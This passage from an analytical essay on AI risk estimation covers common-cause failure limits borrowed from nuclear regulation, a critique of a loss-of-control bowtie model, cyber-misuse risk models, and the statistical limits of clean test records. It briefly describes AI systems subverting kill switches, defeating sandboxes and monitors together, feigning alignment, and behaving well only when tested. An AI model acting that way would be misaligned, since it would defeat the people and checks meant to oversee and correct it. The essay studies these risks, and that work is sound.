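The new figure was at least twice the old one in all seven equipment groups studied. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the international standard IEC 61508 lists a β of 1% to 10% for field equipment, so the suggested values exceed the top of that range. The share of common-cause failures also varied widely between installations. Some had none in certain equipment groups, while others had a very high share.

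Hauge and colleagues studied valves and smoke detectors, which engineers have installed, tested and repaired for decades, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. Nobody has done a comparable count of failures for AI safeguards, so any β (the share of failures with a common cause) for audits, kill switches and treaties is a guess. Developers could start such a count by recording, for every incident, which safeguards failed and whether they failed for the same reason.

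### What regulators let engineers claim

Shared failures are so hard to measure that some regulators limit the reliability an operator may claim, even if it has calculated a better figure. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), generally accepts no claim better than one common-cause failure per 100,000 times a system is called on to act. It judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An operator with exceptionally good data can still argue for a better figure.

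The limits for software are stricter. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, treats software as too complex for the usual reliability calculations.

| System | Best failure rate an operator can normally claim | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system, common-cause failures | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
| One computer-based safety system, fully justified | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
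| Several low-grade computer-based systems taken together | About 1 in 10 | About 90% |
| One computer-based system without a robust justification | About 3 in 10 | About 70% |

The third row covers the ten coin-flip safeguards. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of operators who add up many small credits from low-grade systems, because shared software faults are hard to rule out. If a plant needs two different systems for a vital safety function and one is computer-based, the other should work without a computer.

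Chemical plants have a similar rule. According to the engineering consultancy Kenexis, the international standard IEC 61511 limits when a plant can count its ordinary control system as a layer of protection, and how much credit it can take.

To get from three in ten to one in 10,000, an operator has to show that it built the software excellently at every stage, and then have independent people search it for faults. If they find many, inspectors start to doubt how well the operator built it. Eleven regulators and technical organisations take a similar view in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They agree that testing the finished code isn't enough, and want evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the staff's competence. They say the same positions apply when a nuclear plant wants to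 use AI. Developers would have trouble meeting them with a large language model, since they train its behaviour instead of writing it to a specification that someone could check line by line.

Under these rules, a more severe hazard raises the reliability that a nuclear operator has to achieve, while novelty lowers the reliability that the operator can credibly claim. Both effects make the requirement harder to meet when a hazard is severe and novel, even if severity does not weaken the barriers themselves.

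The severity of a harm's cause, rather than of the harm itself, can weaken the safeguards. ONR warns that the most severe hazards, such as a very strong earthquake, can threaten several levels of defence at once. The closest AI equivalent is probably a very capable system, which might use the same skills to defeat the sandbox, the monitor and the kill switch. A simple program that caused a million deaths through an unlikely chain of events wouldn't have those skills.

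### A bowtie for losing control of AI

In June 2026, researchers posted a preprint, not peer reviewed, that applies the bowtie method to loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. They claim it is the first fully quantified public assessment of its kind. It is useful here because its barriers include audits, kill switches and international governance, and its appendix lists every input, so anyone can redo the calculations.

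The model has six threats. In the table, "deceptive alignment" means that an AI system behaves well until it no longer needs to, and "corrigibility" means that it accepts correction. The last column shows each threat multiplied by the failure rates of its barriers.

| Threat | Chance before barriers | Barriers and how often each fails | Resulting chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | Sandboxing 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
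| Power-seeking | 18% | Red-team tests and audits 50%, international governance 55%, computing limits 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| Locked-in values | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted kill switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.2% |
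| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 12.4%. The researchers gave every input a low, a likely and a high value, then drew 1,000 random combinations. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The threats add up to 89% before any barriers, so on these figures the barriers remove 86% of the risk. A ceiling calculation needs a number like this, but the number is only as good as the failure rates behind it, and most of those are based on little evidence. According to the notes beside many of them, there is "no direct quote" for the figure, and the researchers inferred it from reports that discuss the subject more generally. The rate for sandboxing rests partly on informal experiments in which a person pretending to be an AI system talked a human guard into letting it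 out.

The researchers derived one of the threat rates, the chance of power-seeking, partly from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of human extinction. Those experts presumably allowed for some safeguards already, so multiplying by the barriers counts those safeguards twice. The researchers also say their results agree with expert estimates, but this comparison is partly circular because many of their inputs came from expert estimates.

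The narrow range of 11.3% to 14.4% shouldn't reassure anyone either. The simulation draws each of the 23 uncertain inputs on the left side of the bowtie separately, so an optimistic draw for one usually cancels a pessimistic draw for another. Real errors don't cancel this way, because someone who underestimates AI will probably overrate sandboxing, monitoring and kill switches all together. The result is 4.3% with every input at its most optimistic value and 30% with every input at its most pessimistic.

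The researchers also treat the threats as mutually exclusive, which lets them add the six results. But at the high end of their ranges, the threats' probabilities add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. This assumption has little effect on the total, which falls from 12.4% to 11.8% if the threats are treated as independent instead.

### Why do governance and kill switches make so little difference?

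When the researchers set international governance to its best or worst value, the chance of loss of control changed by only about 5% to 6% in relative terms, from roughly 12.8% to 12.1% or 13.5%. Shutdown mechanisms had a similar effect. Alignment techniques changed it by 10.5%, and the starting chances of the six threats changed it by 36% to 40%.

The researchers varied the failure rate for governance only between 45% and 65%, so this result measures how much it matters whether governance is slightly better or worse than they assumed. It isn't evidence that treaties and kill switches hardly matter. The same inputs can also be used to estimate the effect of having no governance at all.

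| Measure | Threats it acts on in the model | Share of total risk removed at the assumed failure rate | Share removed if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests and audits | Power-seeking | 14% | 27% |
| Hardware failsafe and kill switches | Subverted kill switches | 22% | 35% |
| International governance | Power-seeking and misuse | 23% | 50% |

Each row compares the model with and without one measure, keeping the other left-hand barriers in place. The last column gives the measure's ceiling within the model, which is much higher than the sensitivity test suggests.

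I wouldn't want anyone to quote those ceilings, though.

The ceilings depend on which harms the researchers happened to match with each safeguard. They list audits as a safeguard against power-seeking but not against deceptive alignment, although an auditor could look for both. Listing audits against deceptive alignment too, with the same 50% failure rate, would raise their ceiling from 27% to 46% without any new evidence about audits.

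### What the severity score measures

The preprint's other main result is an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers say this figure is conditional on loss of control, meaning that it describes how severe the harm is once control has been lost. They take it as a sign that mitigation works in most scenarios.

Their own formula contradicts this, because the score already includes the 12.8%. For each of the six consequences, they multiply the chance of loss of control by the chance that the barriers against that consequence fail and by the consequence's severity rating. They then add up the results to get the score.

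| Consequence | Severity rating | Chance that its barriers all fail | Rating × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39% | 3.51 |
| Human marginalisation or extinction | 10 | 22.8% | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 27.5% | 2.75 |

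The last column adds up to about 14.1. Multiplied by 12.8%, that gives 1.80, which is close to the published 1.85. Without the multiplication the score would be 14.1 on a scale that stops at 10. (It can go over 10 because it adds six consequences together. With no barriers at all on the right-hand side, the sum would be 52.)

The published 90% range for the severity score, 1.75 to 1.96, is proportionally much narrower than the range for loss of control, although multiplying by a second, independent source of uncertainty should have made it wider. Either the range is wrong or the simulation included something that the formula leaves out. The formula and the size of the score still support the same conclusion.

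So the score is low mainly because the model makes loss of control fairly unlikely. If every loss of control led straight to human extinction, with no other consequences and no barriers, the score would be 12.8% × 10, or 1.28, which is better than the published result.

The input probabilities look much worse when they are conditional on a loss of control. In that case, the model implies a 39% chance of locked-in non-human values and a 23% chance of marginalisation or extinction. If the six consequences are independent, there is an 85% chance of at least one, and the mildest has a severity rating of 7. The barriers between loss of control and these consequences cut the summed severity by 73%, from 52 to 14.1, but this doesn't show that mitigation works, because the researchers assumed that each barrier works between 30% and 55% of the time.

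### The same model with linked barriers

The researchers acknowledge that they treat all barriers as independent and that this may understate the risk. In places the assumption is hard to defend. For example, one of the six threats is that an AI system subverts its kill switches, and the barriers against that threat include additional kill switches. On the right-hand side, "emergency isolation" protects against extinction, and the appendix describes it as similar to sandboxing. An AI system could reach that point by defeating a sandbox, yet the model still counts emergency isolation as an independent barrier.

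The basic beta-factor formula assumes similar barriers with low failure rates, so it needs adapting. One way is to suppose that in some share of cases the barriers on a line are so closely linked that when the strongest fails, the rest fail too, and that otherwise they are independent. Then

chance that all fail = linked share × failure rate of the strongest barrier + (1 − linked share) × product of all the failure rates

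Each barrier still fails as often as the researchers assumed. For runaway self-improvement, all the barriers fail together 10.8% of the time if their failures are independent. If a tenth of cases are linked, this rises to 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10.8%, or 13.7%. The same calculation for all six threats gives these totals.

| Linked share | Chance of loss of control | Share of risk the barriers remove |
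|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 86% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 83% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 25.1% | 72% |
| All | 37.7% | 58% |

If safeguard failures are linked in a tenth of cases, the risk rises by a fifth. That is about twice the effect of setting the alignment techniques to their worst value, and well over three times the effect of doing the same for governance or kill switches. The researchers did not vary their assumption about linked failures, although it affects the risk more than any group of barriers they tested.

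None of the individual failure rates is below 40%, so they are not wildly optimistic by the standards of ONR, which would let an operator claim about 30% for a piece of software without special justification. Together, the barriers on each of the six lines let through between 11% and 25% of cases, which is within ONR's limit of about one in ten for a collection of low-grade systems. But on the path across the whole bowtie from runaway self-improvement to extinction, the model lets through 10.8% × 22.8%, or 2.5%, which is about a quarter of the lowest rate ONR would allow. ONR's limits are also for nuclear control software, which doesn't try to outwit its operators as an AI might.

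### Do the barriers get weaker as the harm gets worse?

The left side of the model can hardly show whether safeguards weaken with severity, because every line there leads to the same top event. On the right, the barriers against the three worst consequences fail 59% of the time on average, compared with 49% for the three milder ones, which fits the idea that they do weaken. But marginalisation or extinction has a third barrier, international governance, while every other consequence has two. The barriers in the model therefore stop it about as often as they stop resource shortages. Without the third barrier, its chance of getting through would double to 45.5%.

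All of these are inputs to the bowtie. An analyst who believes that barriers weaken as severity increases can enter higher failure rates for the most severe harms, but the calculation also works with equal rates at every severity.

Unforeseen threats are even harder to represent, because they have no line on the diagram. If one such threat had a 5% chance of causing loss of control and no barrier worked against it, the total would rise from 12.4% to 17.4%, and the share of risk removed would fall from 86% to about 81%. The researchers' simulation can't capture this because it only varies the numbers on existing lines. The model could also be wrong in other ways.

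The model's failure rates also stay constant until 2070. According to the appendix, sandboxing becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable, but the model keeps its failure rate between 50% and 70% throughout. If that rate rose to 90%, the contribution from runaway self-improvement would increase by half.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a more careful attempt at this kind of modelling in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out a method with six steps:

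1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each one down into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Have experts estimate how each factor changes at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by random sampling.

In a companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate the yearly damage from four factors:

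yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 groups that each try five times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the damage would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. Safeguards that cut each factor by 20% would remove 59% of the damage.

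In seven of the nine models, estimated damage was higher when attackers used the AI of 2025 than when they used little or no AI. It was higher still with AI that could reliably complete every task in the two tests used. No single factor explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful.

These models start from better evidence than the loss-of-control bowtie. The researchers based their figures for risk without AI on threat intelligence and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each of the nine models. The estimates of what AI adds are weaker. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied them for one scenario, in two rounds separated by a discussion. To cover more scenarios, the researchers experimented with using language models to simulate experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. The simulated experts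 mostly agreed with the real ones on probabilities, but often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI, where the human experts' answers varied most.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The loss-of-control preprint has far less data, yet it says its 12.8% figure warrants immediate policy action. There may be good reasons for such action, but the precision of a figure simulated from inferred failure rates isn't one of them.

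The nine risk models don't provide a ceiling, because they estimate how much danger AI adds, not how much a safeguard removes. Murray and colleagues point out that most developers' safety policies measure what an AI model can do instead of the resulting risk, so nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce that risk. The nine risk models could still help analysts calculate a ceiling. A risk model that follows an attack step by step shows where a safeguard would act, and an analyst could then estimate the safeguard's failure rate at that step.

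The analyst would still have to account for dependence between the safeguards. Murray and colleagues criticize safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, because people who combine the confidence in each part often assume that the parts are independent. They also point out that the conclusion can't be very certain unless every part is even more certain, and they accept that this second problem partly applies to their own method.

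Analysts' strongest argument for publishing numbers anyway is that other people can then prove them wrong. If a model predicts that cyber damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses don't change, someone can find the bad estimate. This works for cybercrime because losses can be counted every year. But the loss-of-control bowtie makes one prediction about one event by 2070, and if that event happens, there may be nobody able to revise the failure rates.

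## How low a risk can be claimed for a failure nobody has seen?

A safeguard may work better than anyone can prove. Suppose a kill switch works 9,999 times in 10,000, and its operator has tried it 300 times without a failure. The operator can't claim 99.99% reliability from those trials, because a much worse switch, one that fails once in 150 attempts on average, would pass all 300 about 13% of the time. So besides the limits already calculated on how well a safeguard can work, there is a limit on how reliable anyone can show it to be, and for failures that nobody has seen, this second limit can be much lower.

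### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for clean records. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that fits the record at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 such trials the bound is 3/300, so the operator can claim a failure rate below 1%, but the trials don't support a lower figure.

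| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 2 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 340 years |

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, since a switch that has passed 300 trials without a failure may never fail. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the operator would then need about 470 trials in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 1%.

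The more severe a harm is, the lower the failure rate that people need to rule out, and when the harm is also new, there are no trials to rule it out with. A bank's fraud filter may face 3,000 real frauds in a month, and customers will report many of those it misses. A safeguard against an AI-assisted pandemic may not face any real case before the one it has to stop.

### Software that must almost never fail

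In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined claims that software is extremely reliable. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test the software long enough before the aircraft enters service to show that it meets the target.

They also showed how little a clean record does for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure,

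chance of surviving another *s* hours = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

If the test is the only evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Being more confident than that requires good evidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini considered several, including careful engineering and having separate teams write programs for the same task. Combining them helps, but not enough to support a failure risk as low as one in a billion. For instance, separately written programs can fail together because they contain the same mistake, which is called a common-cause failure.

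Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion is about what people can know about such software when they have to decide whether to use it. The software might still meet the reliability target, and decades of service might eventually provide decent evidence that it does.

### When the test isn't like the real thing

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose an AI agent completes 300 test tasks without a failure, but 5% of the tasks it will meet in use are unlike anything in the test. On the familiar 95%, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1%. The tests provide no information about the rest, so the agent might fail on all of them, and the overall bound is

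0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

A million more tests of the same sort would only lower it to 5%.

Repetitive tests also weaken the bound. If the 300 tasks are ten tasks each worded 30 ways, they may provide no more evidence than ten independent trials, and ten clean trials only rule out failure rates above 26%.

An attacker will look for the untested 5%. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a defence that covers 99% of the possible attacks may stop only 1% of the real ones. The AI system in Finke's example is a milder case, since it held up fairly well against paid attackers but not against the public.

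Developers change AI models often, so a clean record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Users can also bring out abilities that the tests missed, as they did when they started prompting models to reason step by step.

### The analysis might be wrong

People can also support a low figure with theory, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did when they calculated that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that such figures need a correction, because the theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. The risk to act on is

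risk = P(analysis is sound) × risk if it is sound + P(analysis is flawed) × risk if it is flawed

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and in that case the chance of disaster would be 10%. Then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The risk to act on is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

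| Change to the analysis | Risk to act on |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| It claims one in a billion, not one in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A check cuts the chance of a flaw to 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| New evidence shows that the risk would be only 1% if the analysis were flawed | About 1 in 10,000 |

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

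The 10% is the weak point in the correction. A flawed analysis leaves people with whatever probability of disaster they had reason to believe before they read it; the flaw doesn't make disaster likely. For an unprecedented danger, sensible people may disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand.

Claims about safeguards need the same correction. Suppose an analyst calculates that a set of safeguards removes 99.9% of a risk, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and the safeguards remove only half. The expected share removed is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 50%, or 97.4%. To claim 99%, the analyst would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to below about 1.8%. Adding another safeguard wouldn't help much if the same analyst assessed it with the same model.

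### What the AI companies leave out

Collman and colleagues accuse AI companies of ignoring this sort of error. In a critique written for a MIRI series of personal opinions, they reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. They found no framework that described a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe, before or after safeguards. They also argue that the companies made too little allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

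Meta's framework covered a catastrophe only if Meta could identify a causal path to it and define a threat scenario that it could simulate, so it left out any danger that nobody at Meta had thought of. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that the threats it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the risk well enough.

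Even if Anthropic showed that each threat it examined was low risk, the combined risk could still be significant. If there are 100 unexamined paths to catastrophe, each with an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate, even a rough one such as 5%, of the chance of catastrophe from causes they haven't anticipated. They argue that an order-of-magnitude guess is still useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. A company could publish 0.2% and treat the matter as settled, but Collman and colleagues would reply that critics could at least dispute a published figure.

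They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and they expect that honest risk estimates would scare off investors. Someone who disagrees with both claims could still want the estimates. The critique covers only what the companies had published at the time, and parts of it may be out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

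### Pricing a story

A single figure for the risk of all unforeseen failures doesn't help anyone prevent them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose shrinking the unknown part of the risk by having one group write detailed stories about catastrophes and another put a price on each catastrophe.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request gave the time of day and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could work out which buildings and workers they covered downwind of that corner.

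The procedure for AI would have six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
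6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

As before, risk is probability times severity, but the probability becomes the average yearly rate at which events of each kind arrive at random:

expected yearly loss = arrival rate × average loss per event

The agency adds up this product over every kind of event that people have observed or imagined. The figures below are made up.

| Event | Yearly rate | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
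|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud on a large scale (observed) | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Attack on a power grid (imagined) | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Engineered epidemic (imagined) | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |

The total is $700 million a year. An analyst who looked only at past events would put it at $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow that an analyst may informally include some of the imagined risk. An analyst who included 20% of it would get $220 million, which is still $480 million too low.

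Averages can mislead when most of the loss comes from one rare event. An insurer that put aside $500 million a year for the epidemic would be $495 billion short if it struck after ten years. Carpenter and colleagues therefore calculate the spread of possible losses as well as the average, and show that the analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates both.

The agency should keep writing stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and price. A story's value includes better estimates and ideas for prevention. If new kinds of threat keep appearing, the agency may never have reason to stop.

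The method helps people imagine some events they had not thought of and estimates the risk of those, but it leaves the rest unmeasured. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

Several of Carpenter and colleagues' assumptions are doubtful for AI. They treat catastrophes as independent, but admit that one successful attack may inspire more and that a failed power grid can bring down other systems. They assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero, but underwriters who share a blind spot will all be wrong in the same direction. Their method also requires the average loss to be finite, which makes it awkward for anyone who considers human extinction an unlimited loss. And a hostile AI system might read the published stories and do something they don't describe, so Carpenter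 and colleagues suggest keeping some of them secret.

### A model that no disaster has tested

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts that focused on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. The workshop suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because a model can cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is still useful for comparing safeguards, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound.

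Checking a risk model's accuracy is also hard. An insurer can check a flood model against a century of floods, but there are no AI catastrophes to check against, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of modeling the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers could give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much further they get with it than without it, and compare the result with the model's assumption.

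Researchers may not be able to wait long for this evidence. As attackers adopt AI, it becomes harder to observe what they could have done without it, which is the baseline for measuring AI's contribution. Eventually controlled trials may be the only way to measure that contribution.

Making a model more detailed doesn't always make it more accurate. Going from five uncertain inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be linked from ten to 45. Most modellers assume that the inputs are independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified much complexity, and worried that a complex model could seem more accurate than it was.

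Some modellers prefer to build several simple models and compare the results. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten while both rank the same safeguard above another, and that ranking may be all a regulator needs. The shared ranking is much weaker evidence if both groups of modellers relied on the same experts.

### Could the risk be invisible to science?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the claim that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Nobody should test that by experiment, and even indirect experiments may require building powerful AI, which leaves theory. But they raise the possibility that no model simple enough to solve could settle whether AI threatens human survival.

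They explain their method with an argument about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon because she has pointed it there, and Bob replies that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. Even a crude model might settle their argument if it includes the Moon's motion, but a model that leaves this out can't, however precise it is.

Kovarik and colleagues then work out what a model of AI extinction must include:

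- It must make a serious attempt to represent reality.
- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be simple labels built into it, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The AI system must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings.
- Extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The system must have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers didn't know about.

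A rigorous answer also requires experts to find the system's best strategy and prove that it is the best, or close to it. They can do this for simple games, but nobody can do it for the real world, which has everything on the list, including the many items that those games leave out.

The argument by Kovarik and colleagues counts against treating the lack of a rigorous demonstration as evidence of safety, because there might be no such demonstration even if the danger were real. It doesn't support a high or a low estimate of the risk, since they take no position on whether the danger is real, and the argument concerns AI systems with unlimited power to pursue a goal, which may never exist. They also haven't proved that a suitable model is impossible, and they accept that researchers might learn something by splitting the question into smaller parts.

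### Would any new technology pass?

Correcting for the chance that a safety analysis is flawed produces a high risk figure only when a mistake could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safety analysis of a new oven is wrong. If it is, some kitchens may burn, but the chance that the oven kills a million people is still practically zero, and multiplying by 10% makes it even smaller. Critics might object that these methods would have banned everything from the bicycle to the microwave oven, since nobody can rule out every unknown, but most technologies are like the oven in this example. Collman and colleagues make the same point about construction, where even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people.

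For a technology without such a natural limit, several kinds of evidence can lower the estimate:

- **Limits on the damage.** A model that runs in one hospital, without access to the internet, can do less harm than the same model everywhere.
- **Independent checks.** A second team that uses different methods can reduce the chance that the analysis is flawed.
- **A natural record.** When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. AI has no such record.
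- **Realistic use.** Gradual release provides trials under real conditions, but only for failures small enough to survive.

Carpenter and colleagues also suggest keeping the writers of scenarios separate from the underwriters who estimate their probability. A writer can make the end of the world vivid without making it likely, and an underwriter with no stake in the story can give it a very low probability. This fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an analyst who ignored the story might then do better. They also say that a horrifying scenario doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule, because people would respond to the danger as it unfolded.

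Even when the estimated risk is high, the decision to go ahead also depends on the benefits and on the risks of the alternatives. For example, a new vaccine with an uncertain risk may be well worth having in an epidemic.

### A number, a range or a scenario?

A single-number estimate is reasonable when people have counted similar events and different methods give similar answers. The yearly cost of card fraud is a good candidate for one.

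When defensible assumptions give very different estimates, analysts should publish a range and say which assumptions drive it. Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. In the earlier example of a $2 million shutdown that might prevent a $1 billion disaster, the shutdown is worth it at any probability above 0.2%. If the estimates run from 1% to 10%, the company should shut the system down, and more research into the exact figure would not change that decision. If they run from 0.01% to 5%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so the company has a reason to look for better evidence, or for a cheaper precaution in the meantime.

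Sometimes nobody can defend even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the risk. Collman and colleagues would still want a number, which does no harm if everybody can see it is a guess. But someone may copy it into a bowtie diagram, multiply it by six other figures and report the result to one decimal place. A scenario is harder to misuse in this way and can be more useful. Carpenter and colleagues describe, without giving a probability, a terrorist who makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and spreads it through New York's subway cars. A security agency that read the story could arrange to check laboratories for the ingredients whenever someone asked an AI system for that kind of recipe.

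## What follows if the ceiling falls as severity rises?

Analysts who expect mitigation to work less well against worse harms can model this with a separate ceiling for each level of severity. In the example here, which uses invented numbers, society expects to lose 100 units a year to AI harms, where a unit is any fixed amount, such as a billion dollars.

| Severity | Expected loss without safeguards | Ceiling | Loss left at the ceiling |
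|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Serious | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Catastrophic | 60 | 20% | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 39% | 61 |

Even the best possible safeguards remove only 39 of the 100 units. The plain average of the three ceilings is 57%, but the total depends on how much loss sits under each of them:

total effectiveness = sum of (expected loss × ceiling) ÷ total expected loss

Perfect control of minor harms would save 1 more unit. Raising the ceiling by ten percentage points would save 6 units for catastrophes and 3 for serious harms. A government could therefore pay up to twice as much for each percentage point gained against catastrophes as for one gained against serious harms.

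These calculations assume that every safeguard already performs at its ceiling, which the audits in Gujarat and New York did not. If safeguards now remove only 30% of the loss from minor harms, running them properly would save 6 units without any new inventions. Raising the ceiling for the most severe harms by ten percentage points would save the same amount.

### Changing the assumptions

| Expected losses (minor, serious, catastrophic) | Ceilings | Total effectiveness |
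|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 60 | 90%, 60%, 20% | 39% |
| 60, 30, 10 | 90%, 60%, 20% | 74% |
| 10, 30, 600 | 90%, 60%, 20% | 23% |
| 10, 30, 60 | 90%, 60%, 50% | 57% |
| 10, 30, 60 | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% |

As the expected loss from catastrophes grows, the total falls towards 20%, however good the other safeguards are. It can't go below 20%, so an analyst who trusts the ceilings can give that as a lower limit without knowing how large the catastrophic risk is.

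The ceilings are harder to defend. On average, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues didn't expect mitigation to weaken at the highest severities, so the last row, which uses the same ceiling at every severity, deserves as much attention as the first.

### Severity or novelty?

Novelty can enter the model as a second factor. Suppose the 100 units divide as follows.

| Severity | Known | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
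|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 40 | 20 |

An analyst could multiply each severity ceiling by 1 for known harms, 0.5 for foreseen harms and 0 for unforeseen ones. The ceiling for a foreseen catastrophe would then fall from 20% to 10%, and total effectiveness would fall from 39% to 26%.

But this may count the same weakness twice, since the 20% figure for catastrophes may already reflect the fact that nobody has seen one. Suppose instead that the ceiling is 90% for known harms, 30% for foreseen harms and zero for unforeseen ones, regardless of severity. Safeguards then remove 9 of the 10 minor units, 18 of the 30 serious ones and 12 of the 60 catastrophic ones, which gives the same 90%, 60% and 20% as the original table.

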